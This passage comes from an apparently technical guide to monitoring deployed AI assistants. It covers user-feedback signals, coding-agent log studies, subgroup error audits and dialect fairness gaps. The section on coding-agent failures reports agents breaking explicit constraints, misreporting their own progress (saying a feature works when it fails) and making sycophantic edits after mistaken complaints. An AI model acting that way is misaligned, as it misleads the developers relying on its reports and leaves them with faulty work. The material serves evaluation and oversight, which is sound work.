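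Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame how researchers evaluate the answers. They had models improve 1,000 real answers that users had criticised, with and without the user's criticism. Another model was used to check whether each new version resolved the user's complaint. The criticism raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

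The researchers then selected the cases in which only the version written with the criticism had resolved the complaint. They asked a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the two versions without seeing the criticism. It preferred the version that resolved the complaint in only 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. In the rest, it chose the other version or called a tie.

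Both percentages depend on the checking model's decisions, which agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations (kappa 0.24), so some of the "repaired" answers may not have been better. A second experiment is more reliable because the experimenters inserted known errors into good answers (kappa 0.81). The judge chose the repaired answer in 55% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. When the inserted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time, so it apparently misses errors when the answers also differ in style and structure.

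Some of the criticism expressed personal preferences rather than pointing out errors, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Gemini 3 Flash classified 47.9% of the real feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the rest as personal. A human annotator accepted 86% of its decisions in a sample.

Liu and colleagues' mixed results are a good reason for caution about training on this feedback, because a mislabelled complaint teaches the model something wrong about a particular answer. Monitoring only requires the overall rate of this feedback to rise when answers get worse. Personal requests and detector errors make that rise harder to detect, but they don't cancel it if they stay constant.

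For example, suppose customers correct 10% of answers, 4.8 percentage points because of faults and 5.2 because of personal preferences. If faults rise by half, the true correction rate rises to 12.4%. A detector with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity then flags 11.8% of messages instead of 10.5%. With 20,000 eligible messages a week, the lower bound on the detection delay is about five and a half days. The shop would wait longer in practice, because one annoyed customer may send several corrections in a row. A sale could also raise the rate by bringing in customers with different preferences, so someone still needs to check the alarm by reading some of the flagged messages.

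Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results matter most when two scores conflict, as when corrections rise while the judge's grades stay level. The judge may then have missed a fault, so the shop should have employees grade a random sample of the corrected answers before it dismisses the alarm. The evidence is indirect, because the judge in the study compared pairs of answers, whereas the shop's judge grades single ones.

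## Studies of coding-agent logs: pushback, interruptions and discarded code

A coding agent is a language model that edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Its logs contain more signs of rejection than chat logs do, because the programmer has to do something with the result. A programmer who doubts the agent's code can stop the agent while it works, refuse to let it run a command, undo its edit, or delete the code before the next commit (a saved step in the project's history). Undone edits and deleted code leave a trace even if the programmer writes nothing, whereas a customer who doubts a support chat reply can close the window without responding.

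### What to count and what to divide by

Suppose the furniture shop also has programmers who use a coding agent. A turn is one request and everything the agent does in response.

| Rate | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Turns after which the programmer corrects or rejects the work, or reports that it fails | All turns |
| Interruption | Turns that the programmer stops before the agent has finished | All turns |
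| Refused tool calls | Actions that the programmer refuses | Actions for which the agent asked permission |
| Reverted edits | Agent's edits that the programmer undoes | All the agent's edits |
| Coding efficiency | Agent-written lines in the commit | All lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced itself |
| Code survival | Agent-written lines in the commit | Agent-written lines that remained when the agent finished |

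Coding efficiency and code survival are easy to confuse. If the agent writes 1,000 lines, replaces 100 of them itself, and 600 reach the commit, coding efficiency is 60% (600 of 1,000) and code survival is 67% (600 of 900).

The number of refused tool calls depends on how often the agent asks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. About 20% of new users' sessions are fully automatic, and the share is higher for experienced users, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic. Nobody can refuse an action in those sessions, so a refusal rate should exclude them. The remaining sessions probably overrepresent cautious programmers.

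Experience affects interruptions too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If experienced users' share of turns grows from 30% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 6.2% to 7.4%, even if the agent is no worse and each group's rate stays the same. The shop should therefore compare programmers with similar experience.

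### Pushback and surviving code in SWE-chat

The largest public source for these rates is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories (projects with their full history). Developers had installed a tool that saves their agent sessions and links them to commits. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%.

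To trace the code, they replayed the agent's edits in order, marked each line as the agent's or as older code, and compared the result with the commit. Coding efficiency was 59.4%, and code survival was 65.4%. Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines the agent wrote, and the agent itself replaced about 8%. The method counts a line as lost if the developer moves it to another file or restructures it, so it probably underestimates how much of the work was useful.

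The pushback rate of almost half of the agent's turns may overstate how often it failed. For an earlier release of the data, the labelling model was told to count changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as corrections. Interruptions are also ambiguous, since 32% of them in that release came just after the agent had finished a plan, when a developer may want to adjust it before any code changes.

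Developers can also be wrong. In the coding tests of *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. A mistaken complaint can therefore both raise pushback and lower coding efficiency, so the two measures aren't independent evidence. When rules told the agent to stand firm, one model left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. Coding efficiency would probably rise in that case even though the bugs remained, because the agent would replace fewer of its own lines.

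Because pushback is ten times as common as interruption, the same relative rise can be detected much sooner in pushback. Suppose the shop's programmers have 2,000 turns a week with the rates from SWE-chat, and both rates rise by a tenth. If CUSUM is set to give one false alarm a year, its delay is at least 1.4 weeks for pushback and 25 weeks for interruptions. But pushback has to be detected, and in the earlier release the labelling model agreed with human labels on whether a prompt was pushback in only 79 of 100 cases. If it errs equally often in both directions, the minimum delay for pushback grows to about four weeks.

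### Why the two releases differ

Baumann and colleagues keep adding sessions to the collection, and the results have changed considerably since the earlier release:

| | Earlier release | Current release |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | About 200 | More than 700 |
| Turns with pushback | 41% | 45.7% |
| Turns with an interruption | 5% | 4.5% |
| Coding efficiency | 44% | 59.4% |

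The sample has also changed, so the newer figures don't necessarily show that agents write more useful code than they did in the spring. According to the appendix to the earlier version, just under a fifth of its sessions came from a single repository, that of the company that makes the logging tool. The pushback rate also varied by topic and reached 75% for work on user interfaces. A different mix of projects could therefore easily account for the 4.7-point rise in pushback, as could a small change in the detector's errors. The same appendix describes pushback and interruptions as relatively stable from January to March 2026, with no sign of a steady rise.

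A change in the mix of sessions can't fully explain the 15-point rise in coding efficiency. The current figure covers two kinds of session. Coding efficiency was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, and 55.9% in collaborative sessions, where both the agent and the developer wrote committed code. Any mix of the two would average at least 55.9%, which is above the earlier 44%. The rest of the rise could come from different projects, better agents or a different calculation.

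The choice of denominator alone can make a large difference. The current figure excludes the quarter of sessions in which the developer wrote all the committed code. By definition, none of the agent's lines survived in those sessions, so including them would lower the figure. To separate the effect of the method from that of the sample, an analyst has to apply the current calculation to the old sessions, as with a new detector for chat messages.

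### A falling total can hide a change in kind

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted failures instead of turns. Of their 20,574 sessions, 5,785 came from the earlier SWE-chat release and 14,789 from another logging tool. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes in which the developer's own messages showed that the agent had departed from an instruction or intention. A second pass rejected 46% of the 29,896 candidates for lack of evidence and kept 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

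The count depends heavily on the prompt, as it does with the detectors for chat. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of typical errors from the second pass's prompt, that pass kept 74% of the candidates in a test sample instead of 56%. Of 30 newly accepted episodes, 27 should have been rejected.

The number of episodes per user message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026, but the kinds of failure changed. The table shows four of these kinds. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because an episode can have several labels.

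| Kind of failure | Share of episodes in code editors | Share on the command line | Trend in overall share | Trend within each setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 32.3% | 49.5% | Up | Up in both |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 28.4% | 24.3% | Down | No significant trend in either |
| Misreported its own progress | 20.4% | 26.7% | Up | No significant trend in either |
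| Wrote faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% | Down | Down in editors, not significant on the command line |

For example, an agent that breaks a constraint might turn a small database change into a full migration. One that misreports its progress might say a feature works, only for it to fail when the developer tries it. An operator who watched only the total would have seen steady improvement and missed both trends.

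The evidence of a rise is stronger for broken constraints than for false progress reports. Both failures make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions, which came mostly from the later months. The growing share of command-line sessions would have raised both overall shares even if nothing had changed within either setting. Only the rise in broken constraints was significant in each setting separately.

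The same shift from editors to the command line also affects the fall in the total rate. Editors had 0.132 episodes per user message and the command line had 0.051, so even a complete switch would lower the rate by only about 0.08. The fitted trend fell by about 0.12 over the 15 months. As a rough estimate, the shift could explain a large part of the fall but probably not all of it.

A rising share also doesn't imply a rising rate. Suppose the shop's episodes fall from 12 to 8 per 100 turns, while the share with a broken constraint rises from 30% to 45%. The agent breaks a constraint 3.6 times per 100 turns in both periods, so it has neither worsened nor improved in this respect. The shop should chart each kind of failure per turn, not as a share of all failures.

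Failures also cluster. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. Some projects are probably harder than others, so a week of work on a hard one could trigger a false alarm, as a few returning customers could at the support desk.

### Do better agents need fewer corrections?

If pushback is to serve as a measure of quality, better agents should receive less of it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, tested this on 109 tasks reconstructed from recorded sessions. A language model played the original user and commented on each agent's work. For every run they computed

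$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}.$$

A correction states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only hints at it, as in "Are you sure this works with an empty basket?" Two corrections and three nudges give a score of 2.6. New requests don't count, which removes some of the changes of mind that inflate the pushback rate. The seven models ran each task twice:

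| Model | Runs that solved the task | User Correction per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92, so stronger models generally needed less correction. Much of that correlation comes from the best and worst models, and among the other five it is about −0.63. The two GLM models needed slightly less correction than GPT-5.5 although they solved fewer tasks. The score may therefore reveal a large drop in quality but not a small one.

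The simulated user is another weakness. It can't interrupt the agent or edit files, and it may keep quiet when a real user would object. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replayed 89 recorded sessions with two versions of an agent. One repeated actions that the real user had criticised, and the other avoided them. They scored each replay by

$$s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1},$$

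where $s$ is the share of goals the agent met, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the first request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs five messages where the real user sent three scores 0.53.

With the simulated user from SWE-Together, the better-behaved agent won 55.6% of the comparisons, which was not significantly different from chance. With a simulator that Kim and colleagues designed to react to unfamiliar behaviour, it won 66.3%. The SWE-Together simulated user had a script based on the original messages. In 96.1% of replays, it at least once accepted the work or told the agent to continue, without steering it, mostly because the script had no suitable message for the path the agent had taken.

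Wu and colleagues also gave every model the same tasks, whereas programmers choose their own. According to The Decoder, experienced users probably give Claude Code more autonomy partly because their tasks are more ambitious. If programmers give an agent harder tasks as it improves, pushback can stay level.

### What silence can mean

Pushback may fall because programmers are satisfied or because they are repairing the code themselves. Tang and colleagues point out that their counts omit such repairs, and so probably understate small coding errors more than broken constraints, which developers tend to complain about. Some of the apparent shift from faulty code to broken constraints could therefore come from programmers fixing more errors by hand.

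Tracing an agent's lines of code to the commit detects repairs made before the commit but misses later ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined logging code, the lines that make a program record its own activity, and found that humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to agents' work. They mostly fixed the lines in follow-up commits rather than asking for corrections during review. A code-survival measure would count the original lines as successes.

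Developers can also reject code later, when an agent submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before it enters the main project. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers rejected 46.41% of the fixes that four coding agents proposed this way. They rejected some because the problem was a low priority, not because of the code's quality.

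In SWE-chat, a larger share of the agent's code reached the commit in vibe-coding sessions than in collaborative ones. Baumann and colleagues note that this may reflect better work by the agent or less scrutiny by the programmer. Part of the gap also follows from the definition of vibe coding. A session no longer counts as vibe coding if the programmer rewrites 5% of the agent's lines by hand, so sessions with many manual repairs end up in the collaborative group.

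Some evidence suggests that developers scrutinize code less in vibe-coding sessions. These sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per committed line as collaborative sessions, according to an automatic scanner. The ratio is uncertain because it was about five in the earlier release, where a single scanner rule for JavaScript produced most of the findings, and because vibe coders may write different kinds of programs. But developers in the earlier release pushed back about as often in vibe-coding sessions as in others, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. They may try out the program without reading the code, which would fit both findings.

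Finally, logs may leave out sessions in which a dissatisfied programmer gave up. SWE-chat receives a session only if the developer commits its log, so it misses sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues estimate the effect on their success rating, which averages 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average would be 58.6. By the same reasoning, if abandoned sessions contained a fifth of all the lines that agents wrote, coding efficiency would fall from 59.4% to 47.5%. A monitor with this gap could show an improvement when the agent gets worse, because the worst sessions would be missing from the data.

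### Measures that separate the explanations

Suppose pushback in the shop falls and code survival rises. These additional measures should move differently depending on the cause:

| Additional measure | If the agent has improved | If programmers check less |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's edits that a programmer opens before the commit | Little change | Falls |
| Share of the agent's committed lines that a human rewrites within 30 days | Falls | Rises |
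| Security-scanner findings per 1,000 committed lines | Level or falling | Rises |
| Share of randomly chosen commits in which an independent reviewer finds a fault | Falls | Level or rising |

The shop can compute the first measure on the same day if its editor records which files people open. But opening a file doesn't prove that someone read it carefully, and experienced programmers may sensibly check less once they trust an agent. The second measure takes a month and needs a comparison with human-written lines of the same age, because programmers rewrite all code more often during a redesign. The scanner is easy to run but finds only certain kinds of flaws.

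Independent review is the only direct measure of the four, but it is slow, like the grades for support replies. If reviewers check 30 commits a week and find faults in 10%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points for one week and 1.5 points for a quarter. Here too, the faster measures can show when to review more. The reviewers shouldn't know which lines the agent wrote, since they might check those more closely.

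To detect people who leave, the shop has to log every session from its first request, including those that end without a commit. It can then chart the share of programmers who use the agent again the following week and the share of sessions that end without a commit. The second share should cover only sessions in which the agent edited a file, because many sessions legitimately produce no code. In SWE-chat, for example, the most common specific request was to explain existing code.

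## Audits by subgroup: error rates for parts of the traffic

An average over all conversations can hide a serious failure that affects only some of them. Suppose the furniture shop translates its help articles into Polish and the translation gives the wrong deadline for returns. Polish-speaking customers then get many wrong answers, but they send so few of the messages that the overall error rate hardly rises.

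If $r_g$ is the error rate among the graded answers in group $g$, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the traffic, the overall error rate is

$$R = \sum_g w_g\, r_g .$$

The overall error rate can therefore change because the assistant has become better or worse for some group, or only because the groups' shares of the traffic have changed.

### Forming the groups

Most logs allow several groupings:

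| Grouping | Where it comes from | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A language detector run on the customer's messages | Short or mixed messages; dialects within a language |
| Topic | A model that sorts first messages by subject | Many messages fit no topic; a new sorting model changes the groups |
| Product surface | A log field such as website, app or email | A new app release moves customers from one surface to another |
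| Customer | Account number | Few conversations each, and those few are related |
| Model version | A log field | Misleading unless the shop assigns versions at random |
| Declared demographic group | A form that the customer filled in | Most customers leave it blank |
| Inferred demographic group | A guess from the name or writing style | Wrong guesses; privacy |

The shop should group conversations using only information that existed before the assistant replied. If it sorts them by topic using the whole transcript, a reply that mentions delivery dates can move an assembly question into the delivery group. A change in the assistant then changes which conversations belong to each group, and the error rates before and after the change are no longer comparable.

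Groups can also be too broad. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether open models can define words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city. Their average accuracy was 4.24%, compared with 86.89% for English words. Defining dialect words is harder than answering most support requests, but a language detector would probably label messages in the dialect as German, and the average error rate for German would hide the model's errors on them.

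### Groups that somebody has to guess

Few customers tell a shop their gender or ethnicity. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used first names instead. They took the first message of stored ChatGPT conversations, generated new replies as if the user had a different name, and had a language model compare the replies. The study covered two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and six models.

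They found no significant differences in the quality of the replies, including accuracy, between genders or races. They also counted pairs of replies that reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, correcting for random variation. The rate was below 0.1% for random English prompts, but when they sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, the oldest model's rate for writing stories was above 2%. The tasks covered only about a third of the prompts.

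With this design, the shop could replay 200 stored first messages under two sets of names without knowing any customer's gender, and the questions would be identical in both groups. But as Eloundou and colleagues point out, the method can't detect differences that come from how people write or what they ask about. It also covers only the first reply, since a customer's later messages depend on what the assistant said. The comparing model's ratings matched human ratings closely for gender but less closely for race, so the quality of the grading can depend on which groups are compared.

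The alternative is to guess each customer's group and compare actual error rates. Wrong guesses usually shrink the gap. Suppose 5% of customers belong to a group that receives wrong answers 20% of the time, while the others receive them 8% of the time. A classifier recognises 80% of the members but also labels 5% of the others as members. Only 46% of the customers it labels as members belong to the group, so the measured error rate among them is 13.5%, and the apparent gap is about 5 points instead of 12.

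This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the assistant's errors. If the classifier detects only the customers who write in the strongest dialect, and the assistant makes the most mistakes with them, the measured error rate for the dialect group can be too high. Updating the classifier can also change the measured gap between groups when nothing else has changed.

Guessing a sensitive trait from writing style may be technically easy. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of nine open models, and they could tell African American English from standard American English about 99% of the time. Yang used matched versions of the same questions, which are much easier to sort than real chat messages, but the result suggests an operator could infer such a trait without asking anyone.

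A log with a guessed ethnicity beside each name puts customers at risk if it leaks. Eloundou and colleagues removed personal information before the analysis, published only aggregate results from private chats, and showed human raters only conversations from public datasets. The shop could go further by deleting the guessed labels once it has computed the weekly rates, and by withholding any rate based on very few people.

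### How a small group disappears

Suppose Polish conversations make up 5% of the shop's traffic and their error rate rises from 8% to 20%, while every other group stays at 8%. The overall rate becomes

$$0.95 \times 8\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 8.6\%.$$

To compare two periods with a simple two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the shop needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

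graded answers per period, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the error rates before and after. For a rise from 8% to 20%, that is 127 answers. For a rise from 8% to 8.6%, it is about 33,000. The group's errors are slightly more variable, but the change is 20 times as large, and the difference enters the formula squared.

If the shop grades conversations at random, it has to grade about 2,500 to get 127 in Polish. At 200 a week, that takes 13 weeks, whereas grading 33,000 would take more than three years.

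Grading more of the Polish conversations shortens the wait. If employees grade 50 Polish conversations and 150 others each week, they reach 127 Polish ones in two and a half weeks. The shop can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the traffic. The standard error of that estimate rises only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

### When the mix changes

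The opposite mistake is to blame the assistant for a change in the traffic. Suppose 80% of the shop's questions concern orders and 20% concern assembly, and the assistant gets 5% of the order questions and 20% of the assembly questions wrong. Its overall error rate is 8%. If a new range of wardrobes then doubles the share of assembly questions to 40%, the overall rate rises to 11%, although neither group's rate has changed.

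The overall rate can even rise while every group improves. If the error rates in the example fall to 4.5% and 18%, the overall rate after the change in mix is still 9.9%. The following identity separates the two effects, with a prime for the later period:

$$R' - R = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,(r'_g - r_g)}_{\text{change within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,r'_g}_{\text{change in the mix}} .$$

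Here the first sum is −0.8 points and the second is +2.7, which add up to the observed rise of 1.9. The shop can chart $\sum_g w_g r'_g$, the error rate the new version would have with the old mix. In the example this rate falls from 8% to 7.2%, reflecting the assistant's improvement on both topics.

The customers still receive more wrong answers than before, so the shop also needs the plain rate. The correction works only for the groupings it includes. If Polish customers start to ask more about assembly, their error rate rises because the mix of topics within the group has changed, and the shop has to split the Polish conversations by topic to see this. With 50 Polish grades a week and five graded topics, that leaves an average of ten grades per topic.

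### Li's comparison of pooled and separate monitors

Li also tested how much separate monitoring helps, using the same HelpSteer2 replies and cheap and strong judges. The judges scored five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. A pooled monitor tracked each quality over all traffic, and a second monitor tracked each quality separately within each of six topics.

Partway through each stream, Li made the replies to creative requests less helpful, choosing replies that the cheap judge overrated. The table shows the share of 60 simulated streams in which each monitor missed the fault:

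| Share of replies the strong judge scored | Mild fault, pooled | Mild fault, by topic | Severe fault, pooled | Severe fault, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% | – | – |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 68% | 12% |
| 30% | 100% | 27–28% | 58% | 5% |

The separate monitors did better despite a stricter threshold. With 30 combinations of topic and quality and a false alarm limit of 10%, the evidence in any one combination had to exceed 300. With five pooled processes, the threshold would be only 50.

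The pooled monitor failed completely on the mild fault, probably in part because of its tolerance. Both monitors raise an alarm only if the average falls more than 0.05 below its baseline, and pooling can dilute one topic's fall to less than that. For example, if a topic makes up a sixth of the traffic, a fall of 0.3 in its average lowers the overall average by only 0.05. More scoring doesn't help in that case, because the change is within the tolerance.

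The experiment also favours separate monitors because the fault is confined to one topic. If an update damaged the replies to all long messages, the loss would be spread across topics, and monitoring by topic would help much less. The severe fault was artificial, since it repeated a single very bad reply.

Separate monitors didn't work everywhere either. With the strong judge scoring 30% of replies, detection ranged from 0% to 100% across 28 combinations of topic and quality. The monitors never detected a fault in maths replies and rarely detected one in complexity or verbosity. Li attributes these misses to the cheap judge's scores, which are not very informative about these qualities, and to a shortage of suitable bad replies for the simulation.

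### The price of many streams

Each monitored group adds a chance of a false alarm. If the shop monitors 20 groups and each monitor raises one false alarm a year, employees investigate about 20 false alarms a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the false alarm limit among the groups. With a lifetime limit of 5% and 20 groups, each group's e-process has to pass 400 instead of 20, which roughly doubles the delay. With 100 groups, the delay is about two and a half times as long as with one group.

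Bonferroni wastes evidence when several groups get worse together, as they might if the order lookup failed in five languages. Suppose five of the 20 groups have evidence of 80 each and the others have almost none. No group reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 400, but the average over all 20 groups is 20, which is enough for the shop to raise an alarm at the ordinary threshold. This is valid because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process, provided that each remains valid when the monitor uses information from all the groups. The average shows that something changed, but not in which group.

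To name the groups, the shop could control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false reports among all the groups reported. The e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule sorts the groups by evidence and reports the top $k$ if the weakest of them has at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ the permitted false discovery rate. For five groups out of 20 at 5%, the threshold is 80, so the shop reports all five. A single group would still need 400.

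*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) explains a difficulty with applying this idea to a monitor that runs for years. Even if nothing ever changes, a monitor with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm. Every group reported at that alarm is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%. A longer average run length delays the alarm but doesn't lower this rate.

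Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring:

$$\text{FDR at the report} \leq \alpha \times \text{expected monitoring time}.$$

If the shop updates the evidence weekly and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 52 weeks, it sets $\alpha$ to 0.1/52, or about 0.0019. If nothing changes, the first false report then takes at least 520 weeks on average. The shop could instead use ordinary e-processes, which control the false discovery rate without the time factor but can become slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a similar drawback in earlier methods, which can take long to detect a late change because their thresholds rise over time.

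In simulations, Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that their version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule detected more true changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM with a time-adjusted threshold. Methods that only test whether any stream has changed can be faster still, because identifying which stream changed takes more evidence. The shop could sensibly use the average for the alarm, then have employees grade extra conversations from the groups with the most evidence of a change.

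No rule for combining streams makes up for having too few grades. Ten languages and ten topics give 100 groups, each with an average of two random grades a week. The shop should choose perhaps ten groups in advance, where a failure would do the most harm, and merge the rest. For the smallest groups it can chart repeat contacts, which need no grades, although a language with 1% of the traffic has only 100 conversations a week.

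### Fairness audits as a running bet

A fairness audit usually asks whether a system treats two groups differently, not whether either has changed. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, turn this into a test that an auditor can check after every case. Their method compares the average output of a model between groups. To compare error rates, let $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with one answer from each group. Each pair multiplies the gambler's wealth by

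$$1 + \lambda_t\,(Y^0_t - Y^1_t),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier pairs. If both groups have the same error rate, no bet makes money on average, so the usual alarm threshold of 20 applies.

With error rates of 20% and 8%, the best fixed bet is about 0.48, and the wealth passes 20 after about 100 pairs. In practice the gambler has to learn the size and direction of the bet, which takes more pairs. The number of pairs needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 6 points takes about four times as many as detecting a gap of 12.

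Answers rarely arrive in pairs, with one from each group. When one group is larger, Chugg and colleagues wait for a new answer from the smaller group and compare its grade with the average grade of the answers accumulated from the larger one. Among 200 random grades, each of the ten Polish ones would be compared with the average of about 19 others. This average is less noisy than a single grade, so with a fixed bet of 0.5 the test needs only about 70 Polish grades, or seven weeks. The method can also use weights to correct for unequal sampling, for example if employees grade more of the low-confidence answers.

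Exact equality is unrealistic, so the method allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The gambler splits the stake between two bets. Each bets that a different group has the higher error rate by more than $\varepsilon$, and each has to pass 40 instead of 20. If the true gap is 12 points and the tolerance is 5, detecting the gap takes roughly three times as long as it would without a tolerance.

For more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues put the groups in a row and compare each with the next, so five groups need four tests instead of ten. This reduces the correction for multiple testing, but the order of the groups matters. If the error rates are 8%, 11%, 14%, 17% and 20% in that order, neighbours differ by only three points, and the test takes about 16 times as long as a direct comparison of the first group with the last. The shop would do better to compare each language with the rest of the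 traffic.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. They compared it with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to estimate the gap that chance would produce. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation tests sometimes detected a gap sooner, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. With a correction, they were generally slower than the betting method. The betting method also did better in a run where the model was fair for the first 400 cases and then became unfair. None of the models was a language model, but the method uses only the outcomes, so it should work equally well on graded chat answers.

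### How large the gaps are in language models

Yang also measured accuracy, with 1,200 questions on algorithms, logic, maths and planning. Each question existed in standard American English and in African American English with the same meaning. The table shows the share of wrong answers when the models reasoned step by step:

| Model | Wrong, standard English | Wrong, African American English | Difference in points | Relative increase |
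|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 9.9% | 13.3% | 3.4 | 34% |
| Qwen-3 27B | 7.7% | 12.1% | 4.4 | 57% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 18.9% | 20.4% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 26.3% | 30.7% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Llama-3 8B | 44.1% | 49.8% | 5.7 | 13% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33.3% | 34.9% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 36.1% | 40.3% | 4.2 | 12% |

All eight models made more errors in African American English. The increase in percentage points has no clear relation to a model's accuracy, but the relative increase is by far the largest for the three most accurate models. An operator who charts only the difference in percentage points would therefore miss that speakers of the dialect get a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

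Differences of this size are hard to find in a log. The shop would need about 1,500 grades in each group to distinguish error rates of 8.9% and 12.0% with the two-period formula above. A fixed test set needs fewer grades because both groups get the same questions, so it is probably better for finding small gaps between dialects.

Dialect also affects the unusualness scores. For the same questions, the typical perplexity per token (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) was 1.65 times as high in African American English. A monitor based on the likelihood of the prompt would therefore tend to score these customers' prompts as unusual even when they ask the same questions as everyone else.

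Other studies report larger gaps, but the size of the gap depends on the study's design. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that average accuracy across all questions was lower in dialect, and that it dropped more on questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy on these selected questions was 5 to 16 points lower in one benchmark and 7 to 20 points lower in another. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the gap, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, and a model would get some of those questions wrong after any rewording, even one unrelated to dialect.

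In comparisons across cultures, the language and the subject often change together. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a benchmark on which models answered questions about American culture well but did much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. The drop could come from the language, the subject or both. The shop faces the same ambiguity if its Polish customers mostly buy a range of furniture that the help articles barely cover.

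### Following a gap across versions

Few studies measure the same groups on several versions of a model. OpenAI did so in its material on GPT-4o, with simple science questions translated into five African languages. The models are old, but the pattern is still instructive. The table shows accuracy:

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
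| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 62.1% | 26.1% | 6.1% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 83.5% | 28.8% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9% | 76.9% | 58.5% | 42.7% | 37.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 86.5% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% | 65.8% |

Accuracy in Hausa rose by 2.7 points from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, but the gap between Hausa and English grew from 54 to 61 points. The gap shrank to 19 points with GPT-4o.

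An operator who replaced GPT-4 with the cheaper GPT-4o mini would have gained 4.2 percentage points of accuracy in English and lost 6.6 in Swahili. If 97% of the traffic had been in English and 3% in Swahili, the overall error rate on such questions would have fallen from 10.5% to 6.6%, and the change would have looked like a clear success despite the loss in Swahili.

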